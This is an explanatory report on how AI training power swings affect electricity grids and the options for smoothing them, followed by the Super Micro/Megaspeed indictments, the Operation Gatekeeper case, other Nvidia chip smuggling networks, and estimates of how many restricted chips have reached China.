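The rhythm matters because parts of a grid have natural frequencies, and repeated changes in demand near one of these frequencies can build up oscillations. Choukse and colleagues give natural frequencies below 1 Hz for long transmission lines between regions and 1 to 2.5 Hz for neighbouring generators. Turbine shafts mostly respond above 7 Hz, so the measured swings in demand threaten them less directly.

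In January 2019 an unstable power plant in Florida caused oscillations that stopped only when operators took it out of service. The source was about 200 MW, and a gigawatt campus could produce larger swings. Choukse and colleagues give no example of training damaging a public grid. The closest case is probably Colossus 1, whose load reportedly wrecked xAI's own turbines. A small group of generators has much less spinning mass than a regional grid to absorb changes in load.

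### What it costs to hold the load steady

Choukse and colleagues tested a program called Firefly, which checks each GPU's activity about every millisecond and gives it filler calculations whenever the real work pauses. Firefly can hold the GPU's power draw at its full rating. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it occupied ordinary processors and wasted electricity, and a crash in Firefly could stop the training run.

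Nvidia built power smoothing into its GB200 hardware. The operator sets a minimum power level, limits on how fast power can rise or fall, and a delay between work stopping and power dropping. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power, the feature increased energy use by 10.5%. The chips can also exceed their rated power by 10% for very short periods, so power could still swing by 20% of the rated level. A 100 MW training run therefore could not keep its swings within a utility's 10 MW limit with this feature alone.

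Batteries or other storage in each rack can charge during the pauses and supply power during calculation. They waste little energy and reduce peak demand on the grid, but they take up space and cost more to install. They would have to be especially large to cover the start and end of a training run, when the load rises or falls by its full amount.

The slowdown can cost more than the wasted electricity. For a data centre with 100 MW of IT power, which costs about $3.8 billion to build, assume electricity at $60 per MWh and a five-year life:

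- 10.5% more energy is about 92,000 MWh a year, which costs $5.5 million
- a 5% slowdown wastes about $38 million a year of the capital cost

This favours smoothing in the chip over software as slow as the 5% limit, provided the hardware lasts. Choukse and colleagues considered the hardware's expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's five years. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use, and describes a software alternative. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that another program, designed to use few resources, eliminated the pulses from a large training cluster.

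Choukse and colleagues recommend using both energy storage in the racks to handle rapid power swings and chip or software controls to manage the start and end of a run. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that spreads a sudden change over 30 seconds or more. That would remove the sharpest changes, but NVIDIA says power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond fully to a sudden rise in demand. Operators would still need reserves or a slower start for the largest training runs.

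### Connecting more sites with flexible demand

A data centre that can control its load this closely can also reduce it when the grid is short of power. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they usually have spare capacity. A utility that can supply a new customer with only 600 MW during those hours could still connect a 1,000 MW campus if the campus agreed to use 400 MW less at those times.

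If that happened for 100 hours a year, the campus would give up 40,000 MWh, or less than half a per cent of its annual use at full load. At $10 million a year per megawatt, the low end of Cleanview's estimate, it would lose about $46 million in revenue. The additional 400 MW would earn almost $4 billion in the rest of the year, which makes this a very good trade for a company facing a long wait for new transmission lines.

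The campus could pause training, delay less urgent work or send requests to another site. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes work with the software company Emerald AI, the British grid company National Grid and others, in which an AI data centre automatically adjusted its power use during peak demand while keeping its priority jobs running. The participants have a commercial interest in the idea, and a utility would need evidence that a campus could do this reliably on the hottest days of the year. The reduction must also be gradual, because cutting 400 MW instantly would repeat the Virginia problem on a smaller scale.

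Grid operators are developing terms for customers that accept interruptions. According to the consultancy CES, PJM has proposed an interim service for data centres beside power plants that are waiting for transmission upgrades, and another service that does not guarantee constant supply. In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's broader plan to cut off large loads during shortages, which was to include payments to the affected customers. Other regional operators also proposed flexible demand in their November filings (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

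## The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases: billions of dollars of servers

Exporting Nvidia's best AI chips to China requires a US government licence. American prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, helped supply Chinese buyers without a licence. In March 2026 they charged three men over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers. On 8 December they charged a fourth man and alleged that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

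One of the four has pleaded guilty. The accusations against the others remain unproven, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, Megaspeed or Nvidia. Members of Congress are asking how carefully Nvidia checked Megaspeed, which imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's hardware.

### The March 2026 indictment

Prosecutors filed the first indictment on 17 March 2026 and the court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). It charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

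In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) names the H100, H200 and B200 as the restricted chips in the indictment.

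Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department said that at least $510 million of them reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. In March, it gave no total for the whole period, though later news reports describe the scheme as covering the full $2.5 billion. Freifeld says the scheme began in 2024, while China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) says it began in October 2023.

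Epoch AI estimates that the servers and networking for a gigawatt of IT power cost $26 billion. At that price, $2.5 billion would equip a data centre of nearly 100 MW, and $510 million would equip one of about 20 MW. Both are small compared with Colossus 2 but large for a smuggling operation. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. If the prosecutors are right, Company-1 moved 38 times that value in a few weeks, so probably only a small part of the traffic appears in public trade records.

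### Why the checks failed

A manufacturer that exports restricted servers has to establish who will use them. Super Micro's compliance team relied on documents and messages naming Company-1 as the end user. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives falsified these records together. A reviewer can catch a lying customer by comparing its paperwork with what the manufacturer's sales staff know about it, but this check fails if a board member and a general manager are supporting the customer's story.

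Delivery records were no better as evidence. The servers did go to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, so the records of that delivery could be accurate. But the alleged diversion took place afterwards, when Super Micro no longer had the servers, and proof of delivery to Company-1 could not show where they went next.

Physical inspection was supposed to fill this gap. In August 2025 Super Micro audited the locations where Company-1 said it was keeping its purchases. According to the Justice Department, the real servers had already gone to China, and the defendants had put thousands of non-working replicas in their place. The defendants later reused some of the replicas in a warehouse where the US Commerce Department was due to inspect Company-1's purchases.

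Before that second inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. An inspector who checked the numbers against a list of sales might have found that they matched, but because the stickers could be moved, a match would not have shown that the real servers were in the warehouse. Investigators got better evidence from surveillance cameras, which recorded the two men at work. It is unclear from the Justice Department's announcement whether either team of inspectors noticed the fakes at the time.

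Inspectors could have told real servers from dummies simply by measuring their electricity use, because a working server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW and a dummy draws nothing. They could have asked Company-1 to switch on a random sample and run a calculation that only the real chips could do quickly. They could also have asked for the electricity bill of the data centre where the servers were supposed to run.

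Storing the servers in a warehouse was itself a reason for suspicion, because a real cloud company would want to install them quickly. At the low end of Cleanview's revenue estimate, $10 million a year per megawatt, 20 MW of servers would earn about $50 million in three months. Storage alone doesn't prove anything, because data centres are often completed late, but a customer waiting for one should be able to show the unfinished building and its power contract.

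Even a perfect audit in August would have come about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had left, too late to recover the chips. It could still have stopped later orders and helped investigators.

### Megaspeed's imports and the chips Nvidia counted

Megaspeed imported about $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS. Bloomberg and The New York Times have described it as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS traced its ownership through a network of companies and concluded that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. US authorities began investigating the company in 2024.

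A cloud company has to buy chips to rent them out, so Megaspeed's imports were not in themselves a sign of smuggling. The question is whether the chips stayed where Megaspeed said they were. Megaspeed reportedly bought at least 136,000 GPUs, and Nvidia reportedly catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has tested either count. The larger count is consistent with the import total. Dividing the total by that count gives about $34,000 per GPU, a plausible price for a chip and its share of a server.

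If both counts are right, about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the purchases, were missing from Nvidia's catalogue. At the average price, they would be worth around $1.7 billion. Some may have been in warehouses or at sites that Nvidia's staff did not visit. Others may have arrived after the count, or Megaspeed may have sold them lawfully to another company outside China. A gap this large justifies an investigation, but to prove diversion, investigators would still need shipping records, payments, messages, or the serial numbers of particular chips found in China.

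The count of 86,000 chips isn't conclusive either. The Company-1 allegations show that a count is unreliable if the people counting look only at boxes and labels. And because US rules generally permitted remote access, Megaspeed could account for every chip and still supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies.

### The December indictment

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one in the same case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces charges against Liaw, Chang and a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. It describes the servers as going to China "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers".

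Shao is the owner and chief executive of a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors link to Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that the Justice Department said one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used these companies to hide who the real buyers were.

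Super Micro says that it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. The fullest account of what allegedly happened next is in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), though Inquisitr uses AI tools to write its stories, so its details deserve some caution. It reports that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

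At eight GPUs a server, that order would have come to more than 8,000 chips. Liaw's alleged request does not show that Super Micro delivered them. But if the account is right, Super Micro's compliance team had identified and blocked a risky customer, and one of the company's most senior people was looking for a way round the block. Such a block gives little protection if another company can order on the customer's behalf.

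Inquisitr also quotes a message from July 2025 in which Liaw urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed the month before. The quoted words do not mention Megaspeed, but prosecutors can use them with the earlier messages to argue that Liaw knew who Shao was buying for.

Analysts had earlier treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as two different firms. The December charges newly connect Megaspeed to the men accused of supplying Company-1, but they do not show that the two firms are the same. The dates suggest that they are separate, though a trial may show a closer connection. Super Micro blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, while Company-1's servers were still going to China in April and May, and Super Micro was still auditing Company-1 in August. If the firms are separate, the $2.5 billion figure, which was originally the value of Company-1's purchases, is not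 an estimate of what Megaspeed received.

### Where the case stands

The table gives the position on 8 December 2026.

| Person or company | Role alleged by prosecutors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Arranged orders from inside Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Arranged orders from Super Micro's Taiwan office | Charged, a fugitive |
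| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Broker who prepared dummy servers | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Paid for servers and arranged shipment to China | Charged, a fugitive |
| Super Micro | Manufacturer that the defendants deceived | Not charged |
| Megaspeed | Company for which the defendants obtained servers | Not charged, denies wrongdoing |
| Nvidia | Designer of the chips | Not charged |

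Liaw, Chang and Shao each face three charges of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The first carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five years each. On 8 October, Sun admitted to the same three conspiracies and to a fourth, to obstruct justice.

Sun's plea is the strongest confirmation so far that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but it does not prove Liaw's guilt, which a jury would have to decide. The trial was due in November 2026 but has moved to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Patel says it was delayed because Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defence. Patel also thinks Sun could testify for the prosecution.

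The Straits Times reported that Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for getting round its compliance process. The alleged dummy servers and false records support the company's claim that someone deceived its compliance team. But one of the three was a founder who sat on its board, so the company cannot easily treat the scheme as the work of junior staff.

Megaspeed says that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business". The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation into possible export violations involving the company. Hanson (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that the Commerce Department has also blacklisted seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of them with Megaspeed in their names. Blacklisting restricts trade with a company, and officials can do it without proving a crime in court.

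### What Nvidia checked

Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed before accepting it as a customer. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026).

Neither fact alone is damning, since a new cloud company has no revenue until it has chips to rent, and many private firms have complicated owners. Together, they should have led Nvidia to ask where the money came from. A company without revenue can buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware only if someone else pays, and Nvidia could not tell who that was without knowing the owners and lenders. Prosecutors now allege that Shao, whose company had military ties, financed some of Megaspeed's servers. It isn't clear that Shao was involved when Nvidia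 did its review, but such a review should look for that kind of risk.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own block list in June 2025. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) cites a company spokesperson, who emphasises that the government had not told Nvidia to do this. At the time, Megaspeed was not on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted companies. Nvidia also had not received an "is informed" letter, which the department's export control agency, BIS, uses to tell a supplier that it needs a licence to sell to a particular customer.

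That is a reasonable point, but according to a government timeline that Gioino cites, Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed the month before the block. Such a request doesn't prohibit sales, but a supplier can infer from it that the government is interested in the customer. Whether Nvidia acted promptly depends on what it knew before May 2025, which the public evidence doesn't show.

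Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has acknowledged a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which gave him a private interest in a customer that his staff had to check. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that Huang told senators the relationship continued after Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed. No published evidence shows that the relationship influenced the review or the sales.

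### Huang's testimony

Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors on 1 December 2026 and testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Hanson compared the written statements Huang submitted for the two sessions. In the first, Huang wrote, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." In the second, he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China."

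The first sentence is about what Megaspeed did, but the second is only about what Huang believed and could be true even if Megaspeed had diverted thousands of chips. Huang added that he had seen the reports of possible diversion and wanted to "get to the bottom of this". The change looks prudent in hindsight, because prosecutors publicly linked Megaspeed to diversion five days after the Senate hearing.

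Huang also dropped a line saying he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control and national security laws. The Senate version describes the company's duty to comply and lists new measures, including two executive posts, a board committee on export controls and wider use of Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025. In both versions, Huang said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

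The main admission came in the House session, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. Meeks said Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China through diversion, after denying this in earlier statements. The interview was private, and this is Meeks's account of it. The reported admission did not include that Megaspeed was responsible or that Nvidia knew.

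Gioino reports that the committee's Republican majority listed what Huang did not know or could not recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made and why it had stopped selling. Fortune reported, however, that Huang told the Senate hearing Nvidia had stopped because Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes. If so, Nvidia's staff had the same problem as Company-1's auditors, who could not tell what was in a box from the outside.

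Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". He said Huang's account did not match Teter's and that he believed Teter more. The chief executive of a company as large as Nvidia may well not remember the details of one customer's review, but forgetting is harder to explain when the customer had bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware and Huang knew its former executive personally.

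Huang argued under oath that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because the leaks probably came from its "customer's customer's customer", Oreskovic reported. This fits the Company-1 allegations, in which Nvidia supplied chips to Super Micro, Super Micro sold servers to Company-1, and Company-1 sent them to a buyer in China. Nvidia had no direct dealings with that buyer and relied on a compliance team that a Super Micro founder was allegedly deceiving.

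The argument is much weaker for Megaspeed, because Nvidia had reviewed the company and could stop its supply. If chips leaked from Megaspeed's own stock, they came from a buyer that Nvidia had approved. The alleged order through Japan falls between the two cases. Nvidia had approved and then blocked the intended recipient, but it might have seen only an order from Super Micro for an unfamiliar Japanese company.

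### The senators' case against Nvidia

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing by saying that national security "was jeopardized" and still is. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records his concerns about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Scott asked whether the government could trust companies with sensitive technology without constantly supervising them, and demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

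Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, went further, accusing Huang of putting profit ahead of national security for years and of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify selling to China. The first accusation is partly a judgement about policy, since Huang has argued openly that restrictions on Nvidia would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. As for the second, a false statement that nobody was diverting chips is a lie only if Huang knew it was false when he made it, so the senators need to find out what Nvidia's staff had told him and when.

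Nvidia's incentives support part of the senators' case even without proof of a lie. The company earned money on every chip that Megaspeed imported, and it would have lost those sales if it had investigated the customer and found a problem. Huang wrote in the Senate statement that no company can stop smuggling alone, which is probably true. But Nvidia could refuse Megaspeed as a customer without a government order, and it did so in June 2025.

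Some of the senators' questions are for the government. US authorities had been investigating since 2024, but Nvidia says the Commerce Department never formally told it to stop supplying Megaspeed. Officials may have wanted to keep the investigation secret, but Nvidia could go on selling in the meantime. Meeks has asked why the administration did not share its concerns. Scott has ordered Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, to preserve the department's records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and has asked for a list of all the "is informed" letters BIS has issued since January 2025.

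Two days before the new charges, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, according to Inquisitr. Nvidia is conducting its own review. In early December it told the US securities regulator that its quarterly report would be late because it was examining possible export control violations and checking its earlier disclosures.

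## Operation Gatekeeper and the smaller smuggling networks

On 8 December 2025 American prosecutors announced that an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper had broken up a network that smuggled Nvidia chips from the United States to China. The owner of a Houston company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That is much less than the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, but the court papers describe in unusual detail how such a network buys, disguises and ships its goods. Prosecutors in Florida, California and Taiwan have described similar networks.

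### How a shell company bought the chips

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from Missouri City, Texas, owned Hao Global. The local US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (quoted in Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Hsu nevertheless agreed to buy more than 7,000 GPUs for about $160 million from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, according to the news site The Wire China.

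Lenovo said this was a standard domestic sale and that Hsu had falsified documents. Lenovo did not need an export licence to sell to a company in Texas, but its staff asked who would use the chips. For the first order, in October 2024, Hsu named an American customer, although the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The order cost $10.8 million and was for 60 H100 baseboards, which are circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

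The next buyer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. It sent Hao Global $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time Hsu told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. In February, BIS agents stopped the chips in Atlanta as Hsu tried to export them.

### New labels and a false ransom

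The seizure in Atlanta delayed the network by only a few weeks. By mid-March, Hao Global's purchases were going to a warehouse in New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company in Brooklyn, hired people to cover Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

The Justice Department quotes messages from the workers' group chat, whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". One evening in April a member reported having "finished with all 60". Investigators think these were baseboards. If so, a handful of people had disguised 480 GPUs in a day. At the prices Lenovo charged, those GPUs would have been worth about $11 million.

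A shipping company then declared similar goods to customs as "adapters" going to an air freight site near Toronto. It stated that the goods needed no licence and left their export classification blank. Exporters fill in these declarations themselves, so a false one goes undetected unless an officer has a reason to open the box.

On 10 May 2025 investigators learned of pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent watched two men changing labels there, and BIS removed the goods the next day. The smugglers thought the agent had stolen them and offered $1 million for their return. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of Asiacom, a Beijing data centre company, allegedly helped arrange for six people to inspect the boxes first. They did so on 27 May while agents watched, and the smugglers paid. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, BIS officially detained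 them. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, values the chips and servers at about $30.3 million.

### Pleas, seizures and sentences

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they had received more than $50 million in transfers from China, and the government had seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the wider investigation.

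The $160 million includes attempted exports, and much of that value may be chips that never left Lenovo. Fox puts Hao Global's actual purchases at "at least $60 million". Some of those chips went to China through Singapore and Malaysia, but there is no public total for the chips that arrived.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026. Covering Katy News reported that he had agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could shorten his sentence. The Wire China's account, published after that date, mentions the guilty plea but no sentence. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and chosen a jury trial in Houston.

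On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Hsu had exported the chips without a licence while the ban was in force, so the new policy did not make his exports legal. But it did allow legal sellers to compete for part of the network's trade.

### Other networks

The cases below vary greatly in size. Their values are not directly comparable, because some are for goods and the Florida figure is for payments.

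| Case | Hardware | Value | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (Operation Gatekeeper) | About 7,000 H100s and H200s ordered | At least $160 million | Hsu pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| Florida | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million | One man's guilty plea reported in December 2026 |
| Orders in Thai companies' names | 750 servers, 600 with restricted chips | About $170 million | Three people charged |
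| Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, 74 allegedly sent to China | Not given | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |
| Earthmade | Servers with restricted GPUs | Over $300 million | Owner arrested in October 2026 |

In Florida, the front company was Janford Realtor of Tampa, which traded in GPUs despite its name. Bitworks, an Alabama distributor, bought the hardware lawfully and sold it to Janford, according to Tom's Hardware. Dennis reports that the group sent 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. Axelbank (2026) reported on 8 December, in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*, that a Tampa man had admitted export violations.

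The Justice Department alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers from a Californian supplier in October 2023, intending to send the servers on to China.

The Taiwanese case involves newer hardware. Prosecutors in Keelung allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). At eight GPUs a server, those 74 servers would hold 592 chips.

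The largest of these cases involves Earthmade Computer. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of the company's owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October. Dennis describes shipments from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China, and $176 million in wire payments. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. If prosecutors can prove this, a state buyer got far more hardware through one small company than researchers have found in public purchasing records.

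### Brokers and buyers in China

Fortune Global was probably not the final user of the chips it ordered. The Wire China used a website registration and a supplier's regulatory filings to link it to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company that specialises in data centres. Shengda describes itself as a certified Nvidia partner, but The Wire China did not find it on Nvidia's own list. A broker of this kind can take orders from several customers, find suppliers abroad and handle the customs paperwork, so a customer may never deal with the people who smuggle its chips.

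Some of the final users appear in Chinese procurement records, because public bodies often have to publish what they buy. C4ADS, the research group that also traced Megaspeed's ownership, searched more than 100,000 of these records for a New York Times investigation in August 2024. It identified 12 state-affiliated bodies that had bought restricted Nvidia chips. Several were on the US government's Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, and others were large universities or research laboratories.

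In a later search, C4ADS found that universities and research institutions had acquired at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, so these purchases could account for only a small fraction of the thousands of GPUs smuggled. However, the search counted only chips that the documents named. Private companies don't have to publish their purchases, and military buyers can keep theirs secret. The records are good evidence that organisations with military links want these chips, but they don't reliably show how much of the market those organisations make up.

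Nvidia disputes that the Chinese military depends on its products. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China had more than enough chips of its own for all its military uses and pointed to official guidelines that favour domestic chips. China may well have enough chips in total, but a laboratory whose programs run on Nvidia's software may still prefer to buy Nvidia hardware rather than rewrite them, and the procurement records show that some institutions did.

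Orders range from a few chips to whole clusters. The 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS traced through Southeast Asia and India averaged $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-GPU server. Fortune Global ordered 2,400 GPUs, enough for a cluster that would need about 3 MW of IT power. All 7,000 chips in the Houston case would equal only about 3% of the GPUs at Colossus 1.

Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that such schemes probably could not supply the largest training clusters. But they could supply enough chips for research institutions or military users, which generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Many small networks could also supply a large number of chips between them, especially if one broker combined their deliveries.

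### Prices and repairs

Reliable resale prices are scarce because most deals are private, but the Houston case shows what smugglers paid in the United States. Hsu's first order works out to $22,500 per H100, and the order for Fortune Global to about $23,200 per chip for a mix of H100s and H200s. The 56 chips in C4ADS's later search averaged about $30,400 each, roughly a third more.

That difference is only a rough estimate of the premium, the extra amount a buyer in China pays over the normal price, because Hsu bought in bulk while the institutions bought small numbers, possibly of different models. A dealer's ordinary margin could also account for part of the difference.

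Buyers also give up the maker's support. Nvidia says it provides no repairs for restricted products, so owners have to keep spares or pay independent technicians. If 5% of a cluster's chips failed each year, the owner would have to pay to repair or replace about 15% of them over three years, which a warranty would have covered. The lack of support lowers what a careful buyer will pay and makes it worth testing the goods before they leave the United States, as Fortune Global's side insisted on doing in New Jersey.

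Nvidia's spokesperson called data centres built from smuggled parts a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". That is a good argument against building another Colossus from hundreds of small purchases, but a much weaker one against a cluster like the one Hsu ordered from Lenovo, which had 2,400 GPUs on matching boards from one manufacturer.

### What raises and lowers the premium

A smuggler has to recover the cost of seized goods from those that arrive. If chips cost $22,900 each, the average in Hsu's agreement with Lenovo, and agents seize a share *s* of them, the break-even price is $22,900 ÷ (1 − *s*), before freight and fees:

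- if agents seize 10%, $25,400, a premium of 11%
- if they seize 25%, $30,500, a premium of 33%
- if they seize 50%, $45,800, a premium of 100%

At the average price C4ADS found, a trader could therefore lose almost a quarter of the chips and still break even on the goods. Freight adds little to the cost, since $30 million worth of chips fitted into three trucks. The risk of prison matters more, at least for people whom American or Taiwanese prosecutors can reach.

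Fines may not deter a shell company, which has no assets to protect and can stop trading instead of paying. A large manufacturer does have assets to protect, and it can pay. Fortune (2026) reports that Applied Materials received a $252 million penalty for illegally shipping $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to China. Hao Global's maximum fine is twice its gross gain. If a convicted company pays such a fine and also loses the gain, smuggling is unprofitable only when the chance of conviction is above one in three.

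The customer's alternatives limit how much a smuggler can charge. A Chinese company can buy Huawei's chips, rent Nvidia's abroad or wait for a model that the United States allows. The premium should rise when Washington bans a chip that many developers use, and fall when it permits one. Permission to sell H200s should have reduced the premium on that model, but only if buyers could obtain them legally. It would have had less effect on the price of the more powerful Blackwell chips, which stayed under export controls and include the B300s in the Taiwanese case.

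In November 2026 the Commerce Department said that exports of advanced chips to five transit countries (Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil) would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States, EconoTimes reported. Smugglers would have to find other destinations or better cover stories, and either should raise their costs. But Hao Global had an American address, so a check on a buyer's headquarters would need to cover more than where the company is registered.

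### Why the supply can recover

Most parts of the Houston network were easy to replace. Hsu needed a registered company, a supplier willing to sell to it and a freight forwarder, while Gong's workers needed stickers and transport to the warehouse. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that many people smuggle opportunistically, sometimes alongside a legitimate trading business. If a round of arrests raised the premium on smuggled chips, more of these people would have a reason to start smuggling.

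Hsu was also only one of the suppliers. Prosecutors date the conspiracy around Fortune Global to November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first purchase. Some pallets in the New Jersey warehouse came from a retailer in Massachusetts, and an invoice there named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s. Fox also describes a separate batch that Yuan's company stored and eventually shipped out of the country for Fortune Global.

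The broker's customers and supplier contacts are harder to replace. Arrests could reduce supply for longer if they exposed those contacts, which Hsu's cooperation may help to do. But the alleged organisers at Fortune Global and Shengda appear to be in China, largely beyond the reach of American prosecutors. Manufacturers can do more on the supply side by questioning large orders from companies with almost no assets.

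The authorities also have to find each network first. In this case, Grunewald says, someone reported it "out of the goodness of their heart". He supports a bill in Congress that would encourage more people to report export violations, and suggests BIS could pay them a share of the penalty.

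## How many restricted chips have reached China

Nobody has published an official count of the AI chips smuggled into China. In the most detailed public estimate, from April 2026, Epoch AI put the total at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. It gave a 90% chance that the true number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time and roughly a third of China's.

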